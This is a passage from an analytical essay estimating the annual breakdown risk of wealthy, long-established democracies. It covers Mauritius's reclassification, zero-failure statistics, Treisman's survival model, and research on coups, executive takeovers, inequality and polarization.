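Treisman compiled his records in 2021, too early to include Mauritius, an island state of about 1.3 million people that observers have long held up as a model for Africa. By then, V-Dem had moved it from liberal to electoral democracy, according to the Mauritian newspaper L'Express. V-Dem reclassified it as an electoral autocracy in 2023, after citing new restrictions on broadcasters and journalists and growing censorship, according to Le Matinal's *Democracy still on the decline in Mauritius according to VDEM*.

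Mauritius became independent in 1968, so its democracy was 55 years old in 2023, which would be longer than either Greece's or Venezuela's run. The count could also start later, because the government declared an emergency in 1971 and postponed the 1972 election until 1976. Counting from the 1976 election gives 47 years, which still passes the 40-year mark and is longer than India's 43, the previous record on V-Dem's measure.

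Mauritius had an income of about $20,000 per head in 2011 prices, well short of Hungary's record $26,000 but very close to the threshold for a wealthy democracy. So on V-Dem's classification, Mauritius may be the first wealthy, established democracy to break down from within.

There are good reasons to treat it as a doubtful case:

- V-Dem was itself unsure. Democracy Without Borders, a campaign group, notes that V-Dem's 2025 report placed Mauritius in the grey zone, on the autocratic side.
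- Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2025* (2025) rated the country "free", with 86 points out of 100, up from 85 the year before.
- The opposition won the November 2024 election by a landslide, taking 60 of the 62 directly elected seats. A government that loses so heavily and leaves office had not made itself very hard to remove.

Nord and colleagues date the end of Mauritius's decline to 2023 and say the 2024 election reversed it. They classify the country as an electoral democracy in 2025 and say it might qualify as a liberal one.

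The election result is a stronger reason to exclude Mauritius than its quick recovery, because it suggests that voters could still remove the government throughout. The recovery alone is not enough, since the inheritance risk includes temporary control. A careful count would therefore record Mauritius as one flagged breakdown under V-Dem's threshold and none under the Lexical Index.

### What a count of zero or one can show

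Suppose, for illustration, that wealthy, established democracies have a combined record of 1,400 country-years, equivalent to 28 countries over 50 years. Even if none of them failed in that time, the true annual risk could be above zero.

If the annual risk is *p*, the chance of no failures in *N* country-years is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives an upper limit for *p* of almost exactly 3/*N* when *p* is small, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 1,400 country-years, the limit is 0.21 percent a year. If the risk were any higher, the chance of a record with no failures would have been less than one in twenty.

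The same reasoning works when there are a few failures, with 4.7 in place of 3 for one failure and 7.8 for three.

| Failures in 1,400 country-years | Best estimate, per year | 95% upper bound, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.21% |
| 1 | 0.07% | 0.34% |
| 3 | 0.21% | 0.55% |

Counting Mauritius as a breakdown raises the upper bound by more than half and the best estimate from zero to one breakdown in 1,400 years.

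By the same rule, 736 country-years without a failure are consistent with a risk of up to 0.4 percent a year, or an expected life as short as about 245 years. The record therefore doesn't establish Przeworski and Limongi's claim that democracies above their threshold "could expect to last forever". An expected life of 245 years is still very long, but the risk would matter when planning an institution for 50 years.

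All these bounds are too narrow, because failures cluster. In Cornell and colleagues' list for Europe, seven democracies ended between 1933 and 1936. Similarly, 28 countries that get through the same calm year provide, in a sense, only one observation. If shared conditions made the 1,400 country-years worth only 350 independent ones, the upper bound with no failures would rise from 0.21 to 0.86 percent.

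An extreme case shows how little a calm period can reveal. Suppose that rich, old democracies fail only in rare bad decades, when a worldwide shock brings several down at once. A 50-year record then contains only five tests. Even if all five decades passed safely, the chance of a bad decade could still be as high as 45 percent, since a clean record would occur about one time in twenty at that rate. Nobody seriously proposes a rate that high, but the reasons to reject it come from evidence other than the count.

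The best such evidence is from the 1930s, when the old democracies went through this kind of shock and survived. But that was only one shock, and the danger then came largely from mass movements, street violence, and monarchs or generals. Surviving those threats may not be strong evidence that a democracy would survive elected leaders who dismantle checks from inside.

### How the choice of cut-off changes the count

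Przeworski and Limongi published enough detail to show how the results change with the income threshold. The upper bounds here come from applying the method above to their counts.

| Democracies with income above (1985 prices) | Breakdowns | Country-years | Best estimate, per year | 95% upper bound, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 4 | 960 | 0.42% | 0.95% |
| $5,000 | 2 | 853 | 0.23% | 0.74% |
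| $6,000 | 1 | 740 | 0.14% | 0.64% |
| $7,000 | 0 | 619 | 0% | 0.48% |

With an income threshold of $6,000, there is one failure in 740 country-years. Raising the threshold to $6,055 removes four country-years, including the one in which Argentina's democracy failed, and leaves no failures in 736. An income of $6,055 rather than $6,100 does not make Argentina's failure irrelevant to rich democracies.

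The claim that the risk of breakdown drops to zero at a particular income came from looking at the cases first and setting the threshold at the richest failure. Any set of failures has a richest one, so a threshold chosen this way will always have no failures above it. Wealthier democracies were still clearly safer. If income had nothing to do with breakdown, 39 failures scattered at random among 1,611 country-years would leave only about 40 country-years above the richest failure, on average. The actual number was 736.

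A fairer test is to set the income threshold in advance and see whether later breakdowns occur above it. Since 1990, democracy has broken down in Turkey, Malaysia and Hungary at incomes above $12,700 in 2011 prices, according to at least one index. The record income for a failed democracy has roughly doubled. Some increase was likely as the world grew richer and more democracies reached high incomes, but a forecaster in 1997 who took the threshold literally would have put the risk in all three countries at zero. The limits of $26,000 and 52 years are also records set by past failures, so the next failure could exceed them.

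The working definition of a wealthy established democracy has the same weakness. Someone who already knows the cases can see that its $20,000 income line falls just above Turkey and Venezuela, and that its 40-year requirement excludes Hungary. Keeping the 40-year requirement but lowering the income line to $10,000 adds Venezuela, and lowering it to $8,000 probably adds Chile. Keeping the $20,000 line but requiring only 25 years of democracy adds Hungary. Relaxing both, to $10,000 and 25 years, also adds Turkey and perhaps Mexico, whose fall Nord and colleagues date to 2024.

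Each of these changes also adds many country-years without a failure, so the failure rate rises more slowly than the number of failures. Even the looser groups are unusual among breakdowns. Treisman found that 73 percent of breakdowns in Polity's data, and 65 percent in V-Dem's, happened in countries that had both less than 20 years of democracy and an income below $10,000.

Adding Venezuela and Hungary to Mauritius gives the three failures in the earlier calculation, and an upper bound of about 0.55 percent a year if the number of country-years stays at 1,400. This is a reasonable stress test for a forecaster who suspects the definition was drawn too conveniently. It does not show whether Denmark is safer than Mauritius was, because a count treats every country that meets the definition as equally at risk.

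## Estimating a country's annual risk from its income, age and history

A survival model can estimate different risks of breakdown for Denmark and Mauritius. It uses year-by-year data on many democracies to measure which characteristics distinguish those that failed from those that survived. Medical researchers use the same method to estimate how long patients with a given diagnosis will live.

### How a survival model works

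Treisman's study uses a common version called the Weibull model. For a democracy that has lasted *t* years, the annual risk is

*h*(*t*) = *k* × *t*^(*k* − 1) × exp(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

Each *x* is a characteristic of the country, such as its income or growth rate, and each *b* is the weight on that characteristic. The number *k* determines how the risk changes as a democracy ages if its other characteristics stay the same. The risk falls with age if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. A computer finds the values of *k* and the weights that make the actual record of failures and survivals most probable. Democracies still surviving when the data end count as having lasted at least that long.

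Because the weights are inside an exponential, each characteristic multiplies the risk. Researchers usually report the hazard ratio, exp(*b*), the factor by which the risk is multiplied when the characteristic rises by one unit. Suppose a democracy has an annual risk of 2 percent. A change with a hazard ratio of 0.5 would cut that to 1 percent, and a second change with a ratio of 3 would raise it to 3 percent.

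### What goes into Treisman's model

The figures below come from the 2021 draft of Treisman's study. In the version published in 2023, he reached the same conclusion about the United States but called the fear of a global slide into autocracy "premature", whereas he had called the alarm "exaggerated" in the draft.

In the draft, Treisman ran the model separately for each index, using 3,656 country-years for Polity, 3,229 for V-Dem's electoral democracies, 1,855 for Freedom House and 4,148 for the Lexical Index. The main version has nine predictors, six of which had a statistically clear effect in the Polity data.

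| Characteristic | Hazard ratio (Polity) | Example of a change | Effect on annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per head | 0.54 per log unit | Income doubles | Falls by 35% |
| Previous years of democracy | 0.078 per log unit | Years double | Falls by 83% |
| Economic growth | 0.92 per percentage point | Growth is 5 points lower | Rises by 52% |
| Past breakdowns | 4.35 each | One more breakdown | More than quadruples |
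| The country's own Polity score | 0.84 per point | A score of 10 instead of 6 | Falls by half |
| Neighbours' average Polity score | 0.91 per point | Average is 5 points higher | Falls by 38% |

An increase of one log unit multiplies a quantity by about 2.72, so a doubling is 0.69 log units, and 0.54 to the power 0.69 is 0.65. The other three predictors were a presidential system, the period since the Cold War, and whether democracies were growing faster than dictatorships. None of these three had a clear effect on the Polity results.

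The income effect is fairly consistent across indices. Doubling income cuts the risk by about 30 percent for Freedom House and the Lexical Index and by 20 percent for V-Dem. Past breakdowns greatly affect the estimated risk for Polity and V-Dem but hardly affect it for the other two.

The effect of age is much less certain. Allowing for sampling error, the Polity result is compatible with a fall in risk of anywhere from 35 to 96 percent when the years of democracy double. Age also probably enters the model twice, once as a predictor and once through *t*. If *k* is well above 1, the second effect cancels much of the first, but the draft does not report *k*. Something like this seems to have happened with the Lexical Index, where the hazard ratio for age is so small that, taken literally, a democracy becomes more than a billion times safer when its age doubles. The Freedom House estimate, a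 27 percent fall in risk when the years of democracy double, may be the most believable. Those ratings begin in 1972, when many democracies were already old, which separates a country's age from its time in the data.

Treisman also tried adding inequality, oil and gas income, and state capacity, meaning a government's ability to administer the country. These data cover far fewer country-years. Inequality had no clear effect. Greater state capacity lowered the risk substantially, but the income effect then disappeared from the Polity results. Income and state capacity correlate at 0.86, so their effects are hard to separate. This may matter little for forecasting, since rich democracies nearly always have capable states.

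The model omits some of the things people worry about most in the United States, including polarization, for which Treisman found no usable measure. V-Dem's measure rated the United States in 2020 as more polarized than Rwanda in 1994, the year of the genocide, and experts who know that a democracy collapsed may remember it as more divided than it was. This omission could matter, because Aleman and Yang, who also used a survival model, found that mass political conflict endangers existing democracies, although economic development was by far the best protection against breakdown.

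Treisman looked at public opinion and politicians' norms separately. An earlier study by Christopher Claassen had linked falling public support for democracy to later declines in the quality of democracy. When Treisman reran the analysis by type of regime, he found the link in electoral democracies but not in liberal ones. For politicians' norms, the best evidence he could find was a study of 20 Latin American countries, in which democracies were more likely to fail when powerful groups preferred dictatorship. That result depended on Argentina and Uruguay, where one of those groups was a radical military. This is weak evidence that weaker norms among politicians would be harmless in Washington, since nobody has measured such norms across enough countries to know.

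### The estimates for the United States

Treisman used the latest data he had for each index to calculate the annual probability that a country with America's characteristics would fall below the line.

| Line crossed | Annual probability | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Polity, democracy lost | 0.0004 | 1 in 2,500 |
| V-Dem, electoral democracy lost | 0.0007 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Freedom House, "free" status lost | 0.006 | 1 in 170 |
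| Lexical Index, competitive elections lost | 0.0000002 | 1 in 5 million |

The highest estimate is 30,000 times the lowest, partly because the estimates measure different events. A country can lose its "free" status long before it loses competitive elections. But the Lexical Index figure comes from the model with the implausible age effect and is too unreliable to plan around. The Polity and V-Dem figures are similar and measure something closer to breakdown.

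Under the Polity model, Chile's risk was 11 percent in 1972, the year before its coup, which is 234 times the American figure for 2018. Germany's risk in 1932 was about 5 percent, or 115 times the American figure. The model therefore implies that both democracies were likely to survive the next year, although both soon broke down. The American economy would have to shrink by about 62 percent in a year to raise the country's risk to Chile's level under the Polity model, or by about 42 percent under the V-Dem model.

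Treisman's estimate of the American risk has changed less than his comparisons with other countries. In an earlier article for Good Authority, a political science site, he put the American risk for 2016 at less than 1 in 3,000, with Germany's risk 78 times higher and Chile's 203 times. When he dropped the three unclear predictors from the later model, the American risk rose only to 0.0005 (about 1 in 2,000), but the ratio of Germany's risk to the American risk fell from 115 to 62. He warns readers not to take the exact numbers too seriously.

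The model's estimates for earlier periods depend heavily on when a country's democracy is considered to have begun. Polity dates American democracy from around 1800, and on that basis the estimated risk reached 1 in 25 around the Civil War and again in the Gilded Age, but rose only a little during the Great Depression. V-Dem dates it from 1921, after women won the vote. On that basis the United States was a young democracy in a severe slump in the 1930s, and the estimated risk went as high as 1 in 8. The difference between the two estimates for that decade is largely due to how each dataset treats suffrage.

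### How well the model predicts

Treisman tested the model by fitting it to data up to 2017, feeding in each country's figures for 2018, and listing the 20 democracies most at risk in 2019 and 2020. V-Dem recorded seven failures of electoral democracy in those two years, four of them in countries on his list. A second list, of liberal democracies at risk of losing that status, included all four that did: Chile, Slovenia, Portugal and the Czech Republic. Richard Morgan and colleagues had made forecasts for the same years using machine learning and about 450 variables, and they identified three of the seven electoral democracies that failed and three of the four countries that lost liberal status.

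In similar tests, the model's lists included all five countries that lost Freedom House's "free" status, the only country that broke down by Polity's measure, and two of the four that failed on the Lexical Index. These are good results for such a simple model, but the lists were long. There have never been more than about 45 liberal democracies, so a list of 20 covers nearly half of them, and a random list of that length would have included about two of the four.

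He also calculated how often the model gives a higher risk to a democracy that failed than to one that survived. It did so between 84 and 100 percent of the time over the last five years of each dataset, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. This is strong evidence that the model ranks countries well, but little evidence that its risk estimates are the right size, because the score would be the same if every estimate were ten times too low.

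A better way to check the size of the predicted risks is to add them up and compare the total with the actual number of failures. Treisman did this for 2000 to 2018, using a simpler model that included only income and state capacity and was fitted to data up to 1999.

| Index | Breakdowns predicted | Breakdowns observed |
|---|---|---|
| Polity | 22 | 22 |
| Freedom House, "free" status lost | 24 | 22 |
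| Lexical Index | 30 | 31 |
| V-Dem, electoral democracy lost | 19 | 40 |

He concludes that recent backsliding was "baked in". Many poorer countries became democracies after the Cold War, which lowered the median income of Polity's democracies from around $20,000 in 1981 to under $10,000 in 1994, and some of the newcomers were bound to fail. The match on three indices supports this and weakens the case that democracy in general has become more fragile.

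The V-Dem prediction was seriously wrong, and V-Dem is the index that matters most for this forecast. Treisman could raise the prediction to 46 by adding growth, democratic experience, past breakdowns and the country's previous score, but these additions made the Polity and Lexical Index models predict too many failures. No single set of predictors worked for all four indices, and a forecaster in 1999 would not have known which to choose. That forecaster would also have lacked the later income figures, which Treisman entered into the model year by year.

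A predicted total can also be correct only because errors for individual countries cancel out. Treisman notes that income does not explain why Russia and Malaysia, both relatively rich, became undemocratic in this period, and that Turkey's breakdown was also an anomaly. The model may therefore have overestimated the risk in some poor countries and underestimated it in richer ones, and the underestimate matters more for a forecast about wealthy democracies.

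### Why the smallest estimates are the least reliable

No democracy in the Polity data has failed with an estimated risk as low as America's in 2018. The closest was Greece in 1949, at 0.0021, nearly five times higher. This is somewhat reassuring, as Treisman suggests, but it also means that the data include no failures against which to check the model at a risk as low as America's.

The estimate of 0.0004 comes from extending a pattern found mostly among poorer and younger democracies. The formula assumes that each doubling of income cuts the risk by the same proportion, whether income goes from $2,000 to $4,000 or from $25,000 to $50,000. It sets no minimum risk, so the estimate keeps approaching zero as a country grows richer.

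There could easily be a minimum risk that wealth and age don't reduce. Suppose every democracy, however rich, faces an extra risk of 0.1 percent a year from unrelated causes, such as an unusually capable demagogue or a disputed election during a war. In 1,000 country-years of rich democracy, that would produce one failure on average, with a 37 percent chance of none. The historical record could therefore look just as it does even if the true American risk were more than three times Treisman's Polity estimate.

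The model is good evidence that the American risk in 2018 was far below Chile's in 1972, but it cannot show whether the American annual risk was 1 in 2,500 or 1 in 700. More data will not settle this soon, because at a risk of 1 in 2,500, researchers would have to watch 28 countries for about 90 years to expect a single failure.

Polity's disputed downgrading of the United States in 2020 raises the same problem. Treisman allows that it could be correct and that "a very rare event" occurred. If it was correct, a better conclusion would be that the event was less rare than estimated, since it happened two years after its chance was put at 1 in 2,500.

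### Safe democracies and lucky ones

An old democracy may have survived because it is secure, or because it was fragile and nothing went badly wrong. Svolik (2008), in *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation*, built a model to distinguish these cases. It assumes that some democracies are consolidated, meaning they face no risk of reverting to autocracy, while the rest remain vulnerable. No one can directly observe which group a surviving democracy belongs to, so the model estimates the probability that it is consolidated from its characteristics and how long it has lasted.

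If a share *c* of new democracies is consolidated, and a fragile democracy has a chance *S*(*t*) of lasting *t* years, then the consolidated share among the democracies still standing after *t* years is

*c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *S*(*t*))

Suppose half of all new democracies are consolidated and have no risk of failure, while the other half are fragile and fail at 5 percent a year. The average risk in the first year is 2.5 percent. After 40 years, only 13 percent of the fragile democracies remain, so 89 percent of the survivors are consolidated and the average risk is about 0.6 percent. After 80 years it is below 0.1 percent. The average falls because fragile democracies drop out of the group, even though no individual country becomes safer as it ages.

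Svolik found that economic development, the type of executive and the kind of dictatorship that came before affect whether a democracy consolidates. Only recessions affected when a fragile democracy failed. He also found that standard models underestimate the risk in a democracy's early years and overestimate it later. If he is right, old and rich democracies are even safer than estimates from those models.

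That conclusion depends on the assumption that consolidated democracies cannot fail, so the method has to classify any democracy that does fail as never having been consolidated. If V-Dem is right about Hungary, for instance, the method implies that Hungarian democracy was never consolidated, however secure it looked in 2005. Svolik's method can therefore estimate how likely a country is to be in the safe group, but it cannot show that the group is permanently safe. A forecaster who thinks consolidated democracies can decay needs to add a risk that the model sets at zero.

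### Brownlee and Miao's analysis of a century of democracies

Brownlee and Miao used a linear-probability model, in which each characteristic adds to or subtracts from the annual risk instead of multiplying it. They excluded income from oil and other natural resources from their measure of wealth and identified breakdowns mainly from the Lexical Index. Their 20-year survival estimates for an average recent democracy can easily be converted into annual risks.

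| Income per head | Chance of lasting 20 years | Implied annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Slightly over 1 in 3 | About 5% |
| $5,000 | 60% | 2.5% |
| $10,000 | 75% | 1.4% |
| $20,000 | 97% | 0.15% |

The 0.15 percent figure is about twice Treisman's V-Dem estimate for the United States, as one might expect for a country that is poorer and has no special history. It is below the upper limit of 0.21 percent that 1,400 country-years without a breakdown would give. The agreement is encouraging, though all three figures are based on much the same history.

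The model can't be used for incomes much above $20,000. Each of the last two doublings of income in the table lowers annual risk by a little more than one percentage point, so another doubling, to $40,000, would give an impossible risk of about minus 1 percent. Linear-probability models are known to have this problem when an event is rare. Treisman's formula avoids it because its estimates shrink towards zero without becoming negative, but neither model is based on enough failures at $40,000 to show the actual risk there.

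The two approaches also produce very different estimates of the risk in a bad era. Brownlee and Miao estimate that the annual risk was two percentage points higher between the world wars. If that full increase applied to a rich democracy, its annual risk would rise from 0.15 to 2.15 percent, and its chance of lasting 20 years would fall from 97 to about 65 percent. In a model that multiplies risks, an era that was twice as dangerous would raise the annual risk only to 0.3 percent. The old democracies of the 1930s survived, which favours multiplication, but this evidence covers only one era and about a dozen countries.

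Brownlee and Miao found no sign that democracies are now in an era of higher risk. They estimate that the average electoral democracy's annual risk of breakdown has been 0.4 percentage points lower since 2000. Income mattered more than any other factor they tested. In their model, Zambia's chance of staying democratic for 20 years would rise from 52 to 87 percent if the country were as rich as Brazil.

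Mounk (2022), in *The Danger Is Real*, accused them of reviving a consensus that was "long dead for good reason". He objected in particular that they had been too quick to say Hungary and the United States had survived their backsliding. Another respondent, Ginsburg (2022), in *The Value of “Tyrannophobia”*, accepted that wealth protects democracies but thought they had not distinguished backsliding from breakdown sharply enough.

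In their reply, *A Quiet Consensus* (2022), Brownlee and Miao wrote that their critics generally agreed with them about how durable wealthy democracies are. They said the critics still questioned what the pair had counted as a breakdown, thought hidden damage might be building up, and objected that backsliding harms human rights even when democracy survives. Brownlee and Miao warned against spending time and resources on "authoritarian ghosts" while other democracies were in real danger.

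Mounk's point about timing is a good one. Survival models can handle democracies that have not broken down when the data end, but only if the data classify each country correctly up to that point. If Hungary's democracy had already ended by 2019, as V-Dem's data indicate, recording it as a survivor removes one of the very few breakdowns at a high income. Brownlee and Miao noted that only one major research team had called Hungary an autocracy, and reported that using other datasets did not substantially change the general pattern. But that pattern rests largely on poor countries, and could hold even if the estimated risk for rich ones were several times too low. Mounk's objection was a reason to withhold judgment on the United States in 2022, but it did not include an alternative estimate of the risk.

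### Whether wealth itself protects democracy

Wealth may not be the reason rich democracies break down less often. In *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2007) argued that events long ago put some countries on a path to both prosperity and democracy, and others on a path to neither. If so, Sweden and Bolivia differ in both income and democratic stability because of their different histories.

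Rich democracies fail less often than poor ones. But Acemoglu and colleagues tested whether a democracy was less likely to fail when it was richer than was normal for that country, after allowing for worldwide trends. In data from 1960 to 2000, it was not. The result held for several measures of democracy, and for a smaller set of countries in data going back to 1875. Among former European colonies, the fixed differences between countries were closely related to their histories. A colony's population density in 1500, its date of independence and the constraints on its first rulers together explained 63 percent of the variation in one measure of these differences.

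This method has a weakness when applied to rich democracies. Sweden, for example, was rich and democratic throughout the period, so it had no breakdown to compare against changes in its income. The finding comes mainly from countries whose regimes changed. Treisman also cites later work by Carles Boix and others that used different statistical methods to isolate the effect of development and did find one. He describes the debate as unresolved.

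In *Endogenous Democratization* (2003), Boix and Susan Stokes had also disputed Przeworski and Limongi's claim that development only helps democracies survive, arguing that it helps create them too. Their evidence came largely from before 1950, when much of Western Europe became democratic. Their argument matters for explaining why countries democratize, but it hardly changes a forecast of breakdown because it doesn't challenge the protective effect of income.

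The argument of Acemoglu and colleagues matters more, but income can still predict stability even if it doesn't cause it, as a falling barometer predicts rain. If deep historical differences made Denmark both rich and stable, its income is still a sign of its stability, and its risk this year is still low.

Whether wealth or history protects democracy matters when estimating the risk for countries whose income has changed, such as Hungary and Malaysia, which became rich quite recently. If wealth itself protects democracy, they should have gained much of the safety that older rich countries have. If history protects it instead, their new income was misleading, and forecasters should have given more weight to their short or troubled democratic records.

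If a country's income per person grows 2 percent a year, it doubles in 35 years, and in Treisman's Polity model that doubling lowers the country's annual risk of breakdown by about 35 percent. Including that reduction in a forecast over several decades is justified only if growth itself makes democracy safer. A cautious forecaster would use a country's present income to estimate its present risk, and would not assume that the risk will fall as the country gets richer.

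## Testing the estimate against erosion by elected leaders

Survival models draw on past breakdowns, and coups made up 61 percent of those in Svolik's list and about half in the Polity and Lexical Index data. Coups have since become rare, and elected leaders now end most of the democracies that fail. Estimates from these models will stay accurate only if wealth and age protect a democracy from its elected leaders as well as from its army.

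A model that pools coups with takeovers by elected leaders can mislead forecasters about old democracies. Suppose a young democracy has a 1 percent annual risk of each, and that age cuts the coup risk to 0.1 percent but doesn't change the takeover risk. An old democracy's total risk is then 1.1 percent, compared with 2 percent for the young one, so the model will show age cutting the risk by 45 percent. If coups then die out everywhere, both countries face a 1 percent risk, and a forecaster who still applies the 45 percent discount will underestimate the old democracy's risk.

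### Whether wealth and age protect against both

Svolik tested this with a change-point model, which looks for an age at which a democracy's risk drops sharply and stays low. He found such a drop for coups, from 1 in 33 to 1 in 200 after about two decades, but none for takeovers. He compares coups to a childhood disease, whereas takeovers by elected executives seem to threaten a democracy at any age.

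According to Svolik, coups are most likely in former military dictatorships, while takeovers are most likely in new democracies with rich natural resources or a presidential constitution. Both are more likely in poor and stagnating economies. On his evidence, a democracy's wealth, but not its age, protects it against takeovers.

The result on age is weaker than it seems, because Svolik's data include only 27 takeovers, spread over more than two centuries. A model designed to detect a sudden drop in the risk of a takeover could also easily fail to pick up a gradual decline over 60 years.

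Treisman ran his survival model separately for coups and takeovers. The table converts his results into the change in annual risk when a country's income or its years of democracy double. An asterisk marks a statistically clear effect.

| Index | Income doubles: coups | Income doubles: takeovers | Years double: coups | Years double: takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polity | −43%* | −33%* | −94%* | −82%* |
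| Freedom House | −42% | −26% | −27% | −28%* |
| Lexical Index | −47%* | −54%* | −38% | −43% |

Higher income goes with a lower risk of both kinds of breakdown on every index, which agrees with Svolik. Treisman and Svolik disagree about age, since Treisman's estimates of its effect are about as large for takeovers as for coups. But the Polity figure, an 82 percent cut in risk for each doubling of age, can't be right as it stands, because it would make a 200-year-old democracy nearly 300 times safer than a 20-year-old one. The double counting of age that affects Treisman's main model probably distorts this one too, so the Freedom House figure is again more reliable.

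A country's past breakdowns seem to matter more for the risk of a coup than for the risk of a takeover. In the Polity data, each earlier breakdown multiplied the risk of a coup by about 12 and the risk of a takeover by about 3.5.

In the Freedom House model for takeovers, a democracy aged 98 (the American figure by V-Dem's dating) has a little under half the risk of one aged 20. A forecaster who sides with Svolik would remove that discount, raising Treisman's V-Dem estimate for the United States from 0.07 to about 0.15 percent a year. This gives only a rough sense of scale, because it uses an age effect from one index to correct an estimate based on another. Still, the annual risk would remain well below 1 percent even without any benefit from age.

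### Inequality as a rival predictor

*Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024) covers erosion but not coups. It followed 92 countries from 1995 to 2020 and found 23 spells of erosion in 22 of them, lasting nine years on average.

The cases come from a method that the political scientist Melis Laebens devised using V-Dem's ratings. A country counts as eroding if its government's accountability to voters and civil society and its accountability to courts and the legislature both decline significantly within five years. Harassing journalists, for example, weakens the first kind. Laebens then removed cases in which the decline did not come from a power grab by the government.

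Rau and Stokes used these data to estimate the chance that a country is eroding in a given year. Their main predictor was the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 100 (one person has all of it). Sweden, with a coefficient of 26.4 after taxes and benefits, had a predicted chance of 4 percent. The United States, at 38.4, had 8.4 percent, and South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data, had 31 percent. The link with inequality held in more than 100 versions of the model, including some that used wealth instead of income and one that looked only at changes within each country. Rau and Stokes found no visible effect of a democracy's age, even when they excluded the United States.

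These percentages are much higher than the annual risks in the survival models, mainly because they measure the share of years a country spends eroding. A nine-year spell of erosion therefore counts nine times in Rau and Stokes's data. If a country like the United States spends 8.4 percent of its years eroding, and each spell lasts about nine years, then a new spell begins in roughly 1 year in 100. For a country like Sweden, it is about 1 in 200.

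Beginning to erode is also much less severe than breaking down. Except for Venezuela, Rau and Stokes included only countries that another dataset classed as democracies throughout the period. The sample includes Hungary and Turkey, so both count as survivors. The study therefore shows which surviving democracies deteriorated, but it provides almost no evidence about which of them would break down.

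Rau and Stokes's results on wealth are close to Treisman's results for takeovers once the calendar year is added to their model. In their simpler model, income per head had no effect. But they measured income in current dollars, which rise over time with growth and inflation, and erosion also became more common over time, so the two trends can hide a protective effect of wealth. With the year included, a doubling of income was associated with about 31 percent lower odds of erosion. This effect was of borderline significance, though it became clearer when they compared each country with itself.

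The finding on age is harder to reconcile, though the choice of countries may partly explain it. Rau and Stokes required unbroken democracy from 1995, which excluded every democracy founded later, including many of the youngest and most fragile. That makes any benefit from the first two decades harder to detect. Their result is better evidence about older democracies, where it suggests that one of 80 years is no safer than one of 40.

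Only one of the 22 eroding countries, the United States, clearly meets the working definition of a wealthy established democracy. Poland and Hungary, for example, were too young, and India and Botswana were too poor. If the sample contains about 20 wealthy established democracies, they had one new spell of erosion in about 520 country-years, or 0.2 percent a year, with an upper bound of 0.9 percent. The rate across the whole sample was about 1.3 percent. Rich, old democracies as a group have therefore begun to erode much less often than others, regardless of how much wealth and age each contribute to the difference.

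The evidence on inequality is also disputed. Treisman found that inequality, measured before or after taxes, had no clear effect on breakdown. This finding and those linking inequality to erosion could both be right if inequality helps aspiring autocrats win office but has little influence on whether they then end democracy. Schechtl (2025) considers the research on inequality and erosion inconclusive, partly because most studies compare whole countries and look at income rather than wealth. He instead compares the 50 American states, which share a federal framework but differ in how concentrated their wealth has become.

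A forecaster can use the inequality result to compare rich countries without settling what causes what. It suggests that the United States has a higher risk of a new decline than Sweden, perhaps twice as high.

### Why voters tolerate attacks on democracy

An elected leader who weakens the courts usually has to face the voters again. In *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, an article for the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), Rau and Stokes explain that voters may tolerate this because of affective polarization, which is personal dislike of the other party's supporters rather than disagreement over policy. Voters must weigh the harm to democracy against being governed by a party they detest, and the more they detest it, the more harm they will accept.

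Polarization can let a government survive an attack on the courts even when voters value the courts as much as before. In a hypothetical electorate of 100 voters, 60 prefer the governing party, and each of the 60 would give up two points of satisfaction, on some scale, to punish such an attack. If their preference for their own party is spread evenly between zero and five points, 24 of them care less about the party than about the courts. They switch sides, and the government loses by 64 votes to 36. If polarization stretches those preferences to between zero and 20 points, only six voters switch, and the government wins by 54 to 46.

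This may help explain why Treisman found that public support for democracy in opinion surveys rose in liberal democracies between 2011 and 2017, while the quality of their democracy declined. In the typical liberal democracy, the share of people who said that living in a democracy was important to them rose from 81 percent in the early 2010s to 88 percent by the end of the decade. People can sincerely hold that view and still vote for a politician who undermines democracy if the alternative seems worse.

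The statistical evidence linking polarization to erosion is suggestive. Rau and Stokes found that more polarized countries were more likely to be eroding. When an eroding country was compared with one that was not, a model using only polarization and the calendar year gave the eroding country the higher risk 83 percent of the time. Adding inequality raised this to 88 percent. But they used the same V-Dem measure of polarization that Treisman rejected. He found that it hardly correlates with two measures based on surveys of the public. Rau and Stokes got similar results with V-Dem's other polarization measure, but both measures come from experts.

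Democracy also erodes in countries where few people identify with a party, so polarization can't fully explain erosion. Rau and Stokes suggest that some voters have concluded that their institutions don't work and aren't worth defending, which they call institutional nihilism. For instance, when Andrés Manuel López Obrador was president of Mexico, he told voters that the courts were "rotten" and in the hands of criminals. Voters who believed him had little reason to object when he attacked the courts.

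Voters sometimes remove such leaders. Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's presidential election in 2022, and South Africa's governing party forced out Jacob Zuma in 2018 because it expected to lose with him. But according to AFT's article, the public often judges these leaders by ordinary standards, above all the economy. A government that weakens the courts during a boom may therefore face little punishment.

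### How often a decline ends in breakdown

*How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) uses V-Dem's decline episodes from 1900 to 2019 to estimate how often a democracy begins to decline and how often that decline ends in breakdown. In 4,374 country-years when a democracy was not already in decline, 96 episodes began, or 2.2 percent a year. By the end of 2019, 84 of these episodes had finished, only 19 of them (23 percent) without breakdown. Even if all 12 unfinished episodes ended without breakdown, the share would rise only to 32 percent.

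About 2.3 new declines have begun each year since the Cold War, compared with 0.4 before. Much of the increase is because there are more democracies. In any given year, 98 percent of stable democracies avoided a new decline before 1993, and 97 percent did afterwards.

Boese and colleagues then looked for factors linked to each stage.

| Factor | Decline less likely to begin | Decline less likely to end in breakdown |
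|---|---|---|
| Higher income | Yes | No clear effect |
| Longer and deeper experience of democracy | Yes | Yes |
| Courts that constrain the government | Yes | Yes |
| A legislature that constrains the government | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| More democratic neighbours | No clear effect | Yes |

Unlike Rau and Stokes, they found that democratic experience helps at both stages. Their data include coups and very young democracies, and both would make experience look more valuable. They also measured experience by both how long a country had been democratic and how democratic it had been.

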